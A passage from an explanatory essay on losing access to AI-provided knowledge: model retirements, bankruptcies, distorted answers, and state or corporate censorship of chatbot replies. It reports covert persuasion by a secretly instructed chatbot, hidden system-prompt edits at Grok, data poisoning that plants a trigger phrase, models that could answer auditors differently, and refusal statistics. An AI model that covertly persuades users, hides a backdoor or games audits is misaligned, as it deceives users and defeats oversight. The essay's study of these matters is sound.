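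Retirement is harder on businesses and researchers, who may have built a product or an experiment around one version of a model. They often reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it questions. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that OpenAI was due to shut off seventeen versions in its API on 23 October 2026, including models that customers had trained further on their own examples. The remaining GPT-4o models and the GPT-4.1 family are to follow on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Digital Matters, a small blog for people who run websites, warns readers that a plug-in on their site may depend on one of these models without their knowing.

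### Countries and customers

Some people lose access while others around them keep it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. This applied wherever the company was based, so a Chinese-owned business in Singapore could lose access while other businesses there kept it.

Governments also cut off access. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about privacy, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on military use. Anthropic challenged the government in court. Unlike the Italian order, which affected the public,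 the American one applied to federal agencies, so civil servants could still use Claude at home.

A provider may also reserve its strongest models for approved customers. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards in those two fields. A security engineer at a small hospital that doesn't qualify may therefore lack help that a large company gets. Anthropic imposes the limit because the same help could be useful to an attacker. The loss of access may be worth accepting for that reason, but one company decides who bears it.

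Price limits access less severely, because most chatbots have a free version. In May 2025 Google began charging $250 a month for its most generous AI subscription. People who can't afford that still get answers, but fewer from the best models. A steep price rise would be more serious for a library, school or clinic that had built a service on a provider's API, because it might have to close the service.

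### A provider goes bankrupt

Character.AI, once worth more than a billion dollars, let people create and talk to chatbot characters. People used it mainly for company and entertainment, but its bankruptcy is a useful example of what happens when an AI service runs out of money. The platform cost more to run than it brought in, and the company also had large legal bills, as a December 2026 article by Harrison Dupré explains. Families had sued it over harm to children, including deaths by suicide.

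The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and offered all or nearly all of its assets for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). American law lets a company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy keep operating while a court supervises the sale, so users did not lose the service the day it filed.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won Character.AI's platform at an auction in December. The buyer had been incorporated in Delaware less than three weeks earlier, on 13 November, and a judge made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The winning bid was worth more than $32 million, according to Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and included $24.7 million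 in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer gets the brand, the apps and the AI models, and Character.AI says that it will keep the platform running. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

The platform is likely to survive because a buyer expects to make money from it. A vanished journal had nothing to auction. This suggests that insolvency is less dangerous to a popular chatbot than to a useful service with few customers, such as a model trained to read one regional archive's handwriting.

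Keeping a failed company's service running can also put its users' privacy at risk. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale includes the accounts of some 21 million users, and 42 state attorneys general have objected to it because of the risk to children's private data. Under the terms, adults keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 do not go to the buyer. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, goes further and argues that the court should also pause the sale of the models until it knows whether the company had a right to the data it trained them on. If the court agreed, it might prevent anyone from running the models again. People may prefer that nobody saves their private conversations, whereas the usual aim with a library's collection is to save everything.

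### Whether a rival takes over

For most questions, a person who can't use one chatbot in cases like these will open another within minutes, partly because many users already have a second one. On the morning of the triple outage, Gemini was probably still working, and so were search engines and encyclopedias.

The closest thing to an experiment on losing access came in Italy in 2023, when the data protection authority acted against ChatGPT and OpenAI closed it to users there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used GitHub data to compare the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that get round national blocks rose at the same time, so some programmers may have kept using ChatGPT. They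 had also had it for only four months, so they were unlikely to have forgotten how to work without it. The result is evidence that programmers could cope with losing access in 2023, but it is weaker evidence about those who have relied on AI for their whole careers.

People who lose access to one provider can switch to a rival only if it is working, has room for new users and will accept them. A fault in a shared data centre may take down several services at once. If governments or companies apply the same rule everywhere, a person excluded by one provider may be excluded by the others too. When the strongest models are restricted, people may still be able to switch, but the nearest rival may be weaker in the field they need.

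So far, the general public has lost access often but briefly, and only narrower groups have lost it for longer. None of the AI cases from 2025 and 2026 left most people without answers for more than a few hours. This part of premise 3 is weak for everyday questions, but stronger where a customer needs something that only one provider has.

| What the customer had | What a rival can offer | What may be missing |
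|---|---|---|
| Answers to general questions | An answer within minutes | Usually nothing |
| Stored conversations | A place to upload the text, if the user saved it | Conversations the user didn't save |
| A tuned model | A new model tuned on the same examples | The old weights and the tests done on them |
| Research on one version of a model | The same test on another model | Any way to repeat the original test |

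Stored conversations can contain years of notes about an illness or a piece of work. ChatGPT lets users download theirs, but only while they still have access to the service. A rival chatbot can read the downloaded text, but it may not reproduce what the old one had inferred about the user and stored in memory.

A tuned model is harder to move because the customer usually doesn't get its weights. Suppose a hospital has trained a provider's model on 5,000 letters, each with the correct diagnosis code. If the hospital kept the letters and codes, it can tune another model, but it must check the new one for errors before doctors can rely on it. Otherwise, it has to assemble a new set of examples first. According to Digital Matters, customers whose tuned models ended in October had until 6 January 2027 to train replacements at OpenAI.

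When a provider withdraws a model, it may be impossible to continue research on that model using another one. Suppose a researcher reports that a model gets 12 per cent of questions about vaccines wrong, and a critic repeats the test on its successor and finds 5 per cent. The researcher may have made a mistake, or the newer model may be better. The only way to find out is to retest the original model, and testing a rival's model would not help.

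Providers offer dated versions partly so that users can rely on a model that doesn't change. The first version of GPT-4o was dated 13 May 2024, and OpenAI scheduled its removal from the API for 23 October 2026. That gave people less than two and a half years to check research that had used it. By comparison, the open-access journals that vanished had been online for about eight years.

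## How answers become distorted without anyone noticing

When a chatbot is down or a company withdraws a model, people at least know that they have to look elsewhere. They get no such warning when an answer departs from the evidence, because it still arrives on time and reads well.

Suppose a town's bridge opened in 1931 and ten people ask a chatbot for the year. If eight get 1931, one gets 1913 and one gets 1932, the two mistakes are random, and anyone who asks again will probably get the right year. If all ten get 1913, the answer is a distortion. Asking again will seem to confirm it, and so will asking a neighbour who used the same chatbot.

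Honest simplification also leaves things out. "Water boils at 100 degrees" is wrong on a high mountain, but it serves most people who ask, and the chatbot will explain air pressure to anyone who wants to know more. Calling a medicine safe without mentioning its danger in pregnancy is a distortion, because some readers would act differently if they knew. Users can usually tell when an answer is being withheld. America.gov withheld one when it declined to discuss the 2020 election, whereas naming the wrong winner would have been a distortion.

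Distorted AI answers, like latent faults on a disk, go unnoticed because the service still works and nobody checks for errors. The harm depends on how long an error goes undetected. If 1,000 people a day ask the same question, an error that lasts one day misleads 1,000 people, and one that lasts three months misleads 90,000. Unlike damage to a file, the error also spreads, because people copy wrong answers into essays, reports and web pages, which stay wrong after the chatbot is corrected.

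### Narrower answers

An answer made up entirely of true statements can still distort a subject if the evidence is divided and the model always reports the same part of it. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied models' answers are. They asked 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They phrased the request for each topic in 200 ways, such as "write me an essay about...", and ran the models both with and without retrieval. Another model split the 1.7 million replies into about 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

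The measure of variety is the effective number of different claims,

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of all the claims that fall into group *i*. It works like the effective number of providers but gives rare items more weight. Four equally common claims give a *D* of 4. If one of them makes up 70 per cent of the total and the others 10 per cent each, *D* falls to about 2.6.

For comparison, Wright and colleagues took up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. These had an average *D* of 3,110, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore at least 18.7 per cent more varied than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 was at least 15.7 per cent less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly gives 18.7 per cent as the model's shortfall.

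Most models were much further behind. Wright and colleagues estimate a *D* across all models of about 940 when a model answers from its weights alone and about 1,600 with retrieval. Small models gave more varied answers than large ones, perhaps because large ones memorise more. On topics from eight countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language edition in five cases, and in no case did they match the local edition better.

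But in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, newer versions tended to give more varied answers than older ones, with the largest single increases in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. The theory of knowledge collapse predicts the opposite. The newest model in the study is over a year old, so later ones may have narrowed the gap further or closed it.

The study measures variety, so a model that invented more claims would score higher without being more accurate. Its comparison with search also reflects what a whole population could read rather than what one person does, since hardly anyone opens forty pages about the Berlin Wall. The study is good evidence that people who rely on chatbots see fewer of the available claims, but weaker evidence that the claims they see mislead them. As long as the missing claims still turn up in a search, anyone who suspects that something is missing can easily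 find them.

### Confident guesses

A model that lacks a fact can admit it or make up something plausible. Training often rewards the second. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away *k* points for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is *p*, a guess is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, so guessing pays whenever

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

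Most tests don't penalise wrong answers, so even a guess that is unlikely to be right can raise a model's score. Researchers at OpenAI argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess.

Any single wrong guess may be a random mistake, but the habit of guessing causes distortion. The model's guesses look the same as its knowledge, so it seems to know far more than it does.

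*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, sets *k* at 1, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model answered wrongly, partially or not at all. The October figures below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both by Artificial Analysis.

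| Model | Reported | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

A model with a high guessing rate can still get most answers right. Carbon got 58 per cent of the questions right and guessed on 11 per cent of the rest, so it gave false answers to about 5 questions in 100. Opus 5.5 had a guessing rate of 50 per cent and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 48, which works out at about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus gave more right answers than Carbon, but also nearly four times as many false ones. Carbon is safer for someone who checks nothing, though someone who checks everything might prefer Opus.

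These are also hard questions, since Artificial Analysis dropped those that had become too easy for the models. The test measures recall, whereas a chatbot with retrieval can often look a fact up. Errors on everyday questions are much rarer. More worryingly, the rate rose from 4 to 11 per cent between Argon and Carbon, and from 50 to 59 per cent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both newer models scored higher overall, so a user who noticed any difference would probably have noticed an improvement.

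### Models that learn from models

Some of these errors end up on web pages, which developers collect to train the next models. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described how this could degrade later models, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new corpus, trained a second model on that corpus, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

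When each generation of models learns only from the output of the one before, rare knowledge disappears first. If a fact appears in a share *p* of all documents, and the next corpus consists of *n* documents drawn at random, the chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fact found in one document in a million has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a corpus of a million documents. Once it is missing, no later generation can learn it. Long before the models produced obvious nonsense, they would have nothing true to say about obscure subjects. They would still write well about common ones, so their average test scores might hardly change.

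The result depends on discarding the old text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original human text in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked what happens if developers keep all the old text and add each model's output to it.

A simple case shows why this helps. Let each generation estimate a single number from a batch of data that the previous generation produced, and let each batch add a random error with variance *v*. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after *n* generations the variance is *nv*, which grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the *n*th batch is only one part in *n* of the pile. Its error shifts the estimate by only 1/*n* as much and adds *v*/*n*² to the variance. The total is

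*v* (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < *v* · π²/6 ≈ 1.64 *v*

so it never exceeds about one and two-thirds of the error that was there at the start. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this for a standard statistical model, linear regression, and found the same pattern when they trained small language models.

Real developers are closer to the second case, since they keep their old corpora and filter out poor text. Models have kept improving while AI-written pages filled the web, and Wright and colleagues measured a rise in variety, which doesn't fit a collapse either. New knowledge is more vulnerable because old human text doesn't cover next year's events. If fewer people write about those events in public, machine-written pages will make up more of the text available for training. Wright and colleagues similarly warn that retrieval widens the range of a model's answers only while the pages it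 finds are mostly written by people.

### Instructions that users can't see

A provider can also distort answers on purpose by changing the system prompt. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing its prompts.

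Users caught this within hours because Grok was bringing up South Africa in conversations about baseball. Three months earlier, Grok's prompt had contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. That instruction was harder to notice because each answer looked normal by itself. Users found it only because Grok displayed some of its reasoning, which mentioned the instruction. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction.

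Both cases came to light through luck or clumsiness, so they are weak evidence of how often prompts distort answers elsewhere. A competently written prompt would affect only people who asked about the subject, on a chatbot that kept its reasoning and its prompt private. Publishing prompts helps, but outsiders can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

### Text planted for models to find

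People without access to a provider's systems can still influence its answers by changing the text its model draws on. One method is "generative engine optimisation", which means writing web pages so that chatbots will use them. Anyone with a website can try it, and political campaigns have taken an interest.

The best-known attempt to plant false claims in chatbot answers is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles a year but have very few human readers. In March 2025 the rating company NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network, and they repeated the stories in a third of their replies. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found false claims in only about 5 per cent of replies and links to the network in 8 per cent. The links appeared mostly when the question was so narrow that few reliable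 sites had covered it. The two tests used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Together they suggest that planted pages have little effect where good sources are plentiful, and more where public sources have become scarce.

Planted text can also affect a model's weights. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes on corpora containing a few poisoned documents. About 250 were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The number hardly changed with model size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker therefore doesn't need to plant proportionally more documents as corpora grow.

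Teaching a model a false fact should be harder than teaching it to respond to the trigger phrase. The phrase appeared nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing contradicted the poisoned documents, whereas thousands of pages contradict a false date for the French Revolution. The experiment is a better guide to how answers could be distorted about a village, a minor drug or a new chemical that only a handful of pages describe.

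### Covert persuasion

A chatbot could also try to change people's minds without telling them. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it in everyday life. After four weeks to get used to it, some voters got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. They used this version for eight weeks. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

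| | Change in the opinion index (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect may have been zero, since its margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

The chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. This doesn't fully explain the small effect, which was still only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations among those the chatbot did argue with. These users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, and were less willing to recommend it.

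Some of the gap comes from timing. Participants answered the questions right after the open conversation, when its effect was freshest, but weeks after many of the covert remarks. They also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. On the other hand, the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so a company that tried this with abortion or immigration would probably sway people less.

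A smaller experiment within the study bears more directly on distorted answers. In the third week, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly gave half of them a favourable account and the other half a balanced one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, five times as much as the covert campaign, and 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. These people had come to the chatbot to discuss the subject. So has someone who asks it when the bridge opened, and that person has no opinion to defend. The main result is therefore reassuring about political messages slipped into conversations about holidays and recipes, but much less reassuring about false answers to questions that people actually ask.

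### How to audit answers

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders who regularly put the same prompts to it could detect a change. The same is true of the other distortions. An audit could work like this:

1. Auditors write a fixed set of questions and store a copy of the source that settles each one, together with its digest.
2. At regular intervals, they put every question to every large provider, through the same apps the public uses and from several accounts.
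3. They grade each reply against the stored source, not against last month's reply, and update the source when the facts change.
4. They publish every change in the results, together with the full replies, the date and the name of the model.

Replies vary by chance, so auditors have to ask each question many times. If 5 out of 100 replies to a question used to be wrong and 15 out of 100 are wrong now, something has probably changed. The same increase in a sample of 20, from one wrong reply to three, would be almost no evidence of a change. Even with 100 replies per question, a long list of questions will produce some jumps by chance, so auditors should repeat the questions with suspicious jumps before they publish.

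They should also save what providers publish about themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2 per cent. By 5.20 that afternoon the figure was 2 per cent. Fortune (2026) could trace the change because the Internet Archive had saved the page six times that day. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate. That may be so, but without the saved copies readers would have known only the lower figure.

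An audit that uses a fixed list of questions catches broad distortions far better than narrow ones. Suppose people ask a million different questions and the audit covers a thousand of them. If a provider distorts the answer to only one of the million, the audit has a 0.1 per cent chance of covering it. If the provider distorts a thousand answers, picked at random, the chance of covering at least one is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The audit would therefore soon pick up a general political slant but would probably miss a favour to one advertiser.

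Direct questions would also have missed Grok's remarks about South Africa, which came up in conversations about other topics. Auditors can also hold ordinary conversations with a chatbot. If it inserted its message into 3.4 per cent of them, as the chatbot in the experiment did, there would be a 97 per cent chance of the message appearing at least once in a hundred conversations. Recognising the message is harder, because a remark about basic income looks natural in a conversation about jobs. Auditors would have to count such remarks and compare the count with that for an earlier version of the chatbot.

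Chatbots that remember their users may answer a new test account differently from a long-standing customer's, so the Princeton audit of ChatGPT used real people's accounts. A dishonest provider could also have its chatbot answer auditors differently. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner when they detected an official emissions test, and published audit questions are easier to detect than an emissions test. A provider could also train its model on the answers to those questions. Auditors can guard against this by keeping half of the questions secret and comparing a model's scores on the two halves. Artificial Analysis does this with its recall test, and the average difference across 86 models was 0.2 points, which gives no sign that developers have trained their models on the public questions.

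This kind of audit can't check an answer when there is no stored source to compare it with, as with questions about a company's unpublished results or practical knowledge that people now share only with a chatbot.

Frequent releases leave auditors little time to find a distortion before the model is replaced. Google brought out four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, dates the first, Argon, to 30 September and reports that the fourth, Neon, replaced it in the Gemini app in mid-November. An auditor who tested once a quarter could have missed Argon. With monthly tests, a distortion present from the first day would go undetected for about two weeks on average. If grading and checking took another two weeks, the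 warning would come out in late October, only three weeks before Neon replaced Argon and just as Google was starting to release Argon's successors.

Each release also makes it harder to tell why an answer changed, because the cause might be the new weights, a new prompt or a changed web page. Auditors can narrow this down by asking a dated version of the model the same question through the provider's API, which leaves out the app's instructions. If that version still gives the right answer and the app doesn't, the prompt or the retrieved pages are the likelier cause. Companies can also edit a prompt on any day without announcing a release, so auditors have to test between releases too. Another AI model can grade thousands of replies overnight, but it may have learned the same errors, so people still have to check a sample of its grades against the stored sources.

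## How knowledge is withheld by order or policy

When America.gov stopped naming the winner of the 2020 election, anyone who wanted the name could still find it in seconds. An order to withhold an answer takes knowledge away from people only if three conditions hold:

1. The service could otherwise have given the answer.
2. Someone with power over the provider, such as a government, a court, an owner or a manager, prevents it.
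3. The user cannot easily get the answer elsewhere.

An order that meets only the first two conditions is an attempt at censorship, and the refusals on America.gov were at most that. The word "easily" matters because most people give up when information is hard to reach. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argued in the 2018 book *Censored* that China's internet controls work largely in this way, by making information slower or more troublesome to reach.

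The second condition separates censorship from neglect. *Epistemic Subordination* argues that models absorb minority ways of thinking without censoring them, so that these ways of thinking are present in the training data but rarely shape the answers. People may lose just as much this way as through censorship, but there is no order for a court or a journalist to uncover.

### Hard cases

Chatbots refuse to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. This may well count as censorship, since the model may have the information, the company prohibits sharing it, and rival chatbots refuse too. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) avoids that result by using the word only for refusals tied to politically sensitive content. But then somebody has to decide what is political, and governments that suppress news of a protest often say they are protecting public safety. It is simpler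 to call both kinds of refusal censorship and argue separately about whether each is justified. The case for withholding the pathogen instructions is very strong.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, offer a more practical test, calling a refusal "global" if models from many companies share it and "local" if it is peculiar to one. The test matters when counting refusals, because a refusal on a sensitive Chinese topic may not be local. An OpenAI model also refused about 83 per cent of an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on such topics, mostly because the requests were harmful in themselves. Agreement between companies doesn't prove that a refusal is right, though, because they may all be following the same bad rule.

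Removing a private person's data is harder to classify. In 2014 the European Union's highest court upheld a Spanish man's right to have Google drop a link to an old newspaper notice about his debts from searches for his name. The newspaper kept the notice online, so a determined reader could still find it, but hardly anyone would. Society lost very little by this, though it would have lost more if he had been running for office.

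A court order or other demand to suppress a defamatory falsehood takes away knowledge only when a company carries it out too broadly. ChatGPT once wrongly described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery, and Hood threatened to sue. By late 2024, ChatGPT was cutting off any reply that contained his name, which also blocked the truth that he had helped expose the bribery.

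A company's silence about itself only partly meets the definition. Keeping an internal safety report from its chatbot is ordinary secrecy, because the chatbot could not have answered questions about it. Telling the chatbot not to discuss a lawsuit that newspapers have covered is attempted censorship, which works only on people who haven't seen the coverage.

The clearest case is mainland China's legal ban on discussing the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. The state also blocks many of the foreign sites and chatbots that would describe it. If a model refuses to discuss the massacre, a user in Stockholm can switch to another more easily than a user in mainland China can.

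### Where an answer can be stopped

Besides the system prompt, there are four main places to withhold an answer.

| Where | Who can order it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, or a state that regulates the data | Usually nothing |
| Later training | The developer, or a regulator that inspects models | A refusal or a fluent stock answer |
| Filters on questions and answers | Whoever runs the service, or a state with power over them | Often an error or a fixed message |
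| Search index | The search company, a court or a regulator | Nothing, since a missing page leaves no gap |

Choosing the training data is the least visible way to withhold knowledge, although some developers are open about it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, partly by topic, because Russian law suppresses competing views. The model's users will not know this unless they read the paper.

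A state can also influence a training corpus without contacting any developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found more than 3.1 million documents matching state-coordinated news in the Chinese part of a public training corpus, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Repetition on this scale can change a model's answers, and deleting critical pages from the web keeps them out of every corpus collected afterwards. If censorship means withholding an answer the model could have given, it doesn't include cases where these deletions kept the model from ever learning the fact. These cases are worse for the user than a filter, because changing the model's instructions won't bring the answer back.

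A few examples in later training can make a model withhold answers it could otherwise give. Naseh and colleagues trained a small model on a set of 1,000 examples to which they had added stock answers about Taiwan. With ten of these answers in the set, the model withheld a proper reply to 82 per cent of test questions about Taiwan, and with thirty, to 95.5 per cent. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. It also began to withhold answers on other sensitive subjects that the added examples had not covered.

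Filters usually leave traces. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of a reply. *GigaChat Family* (2025) states that the API for GigaChat, which was developed in Russia, includes a censorship filter. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) uses such traces to infer where a refusal came from. Errors and word-for-word identical messages suggest a filter, while refusals that vary in wording suggest training.

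### How much models withhold

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on political facts. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally a hundred times each, in 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 3 per cent of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers, and one described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

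Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese models refused more than American ones because they were weaker or because they had learned from a censored web. The gap was much smaller on thirty less sensitive topics, so weakness can't explain all of it. All the models tested in both languages refused more in Chinese than in English, as expected if they had learned from a censored web, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, predates the 2023 rules on AI. That fits the idea that regulation is responsible, but Pan and Xu warn that their study can't prove it.

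Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. A model that was merely cautious about politics would have refused all three about equally. Four American models also refused more of the requests set in China (23 per cent) than of those set in the foreign democracy (none).

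The Chinese models were especially reluctant to help people organise. They refused 54 per cent of requests to organise support for the government, compared with 42 per cent of requests that merely criticised it. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media also left much criticism alone but deleted posts that might bring people together. However, these refusals are a better measure of help with politics than of access to knowledge, because refusing to draft a petition does not withhold a fact.

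The same limit applies to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against such criticism, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) do not. The board sent its requests in English from Australia, where none of those laws applies. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of the requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the others.

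| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The two DeepSeek models look much like Google's and Meta's on this test. Nobody has shown that a foreign government asked the American companies for this behavior. The models may have learned it from their training data, or from general training to avoid putting people at risk.

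AI providers often withhold the most about politics in their own countries. Noels and colleagues gave 14 models from five countries the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 2,371 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six languages as each model supported. Only 3.3 per cent of the replies were refusals, and some of those may have occurred because the model lacked information about the person. The two Russian models refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other rich countries.

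### When the weights leave China

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so people abroad could run it without the company's filters. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly but that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 withheld answers even on private machines, so the behaviour was in the weights. In 97 per cent of cases it gave a stock reply favourable to China instead of openly refusing. Given the same prompts in translation, it withheld answers almost as often in Chinese as in English, but only 81 per cent of the time in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi.

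Related models differed widely in how often they withheld answers. DeepSeek-V3 did so for about 13 per cent of the prompts, while six smaller models, which DeepSeek had made by training other companies' open models on R1's output, did so for 0.3 per cent or less. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar contrast on the subject of detention camps for Uyghurs. But developers who build directly on Chinese models may find the official line hard to remove, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the Swedish government agency MPF.

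A model's answers can also depend heavily on the language of the question. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, evaluated the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. Chinese speakers who have left China may therefore still encounter its censorship, a harm that *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also warns of.

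### What governments can order

China directly regulates the answers AI services give. Its 2023 Interim Measures require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. Pan and Xu describe a 2025 enforcement campaign in which the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

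The European Union can restrict information in several narrow ways, though it does not license opinions. Its data protection law lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, and companies that break the law can be fined up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover. National courts can act against defamation and, in many member states, Holocaust denial. In March 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and the European Commission told search engines to remove them from their results. A chatbot that uses those search engines to look things up won't find the pages either.

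In the United States, the First Amendment stops the government from ordering most private companies to suppress lawful political speech. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not evade this limit by threatening a company's business partners. Officials still pressure companies, however. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from four AI companies because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

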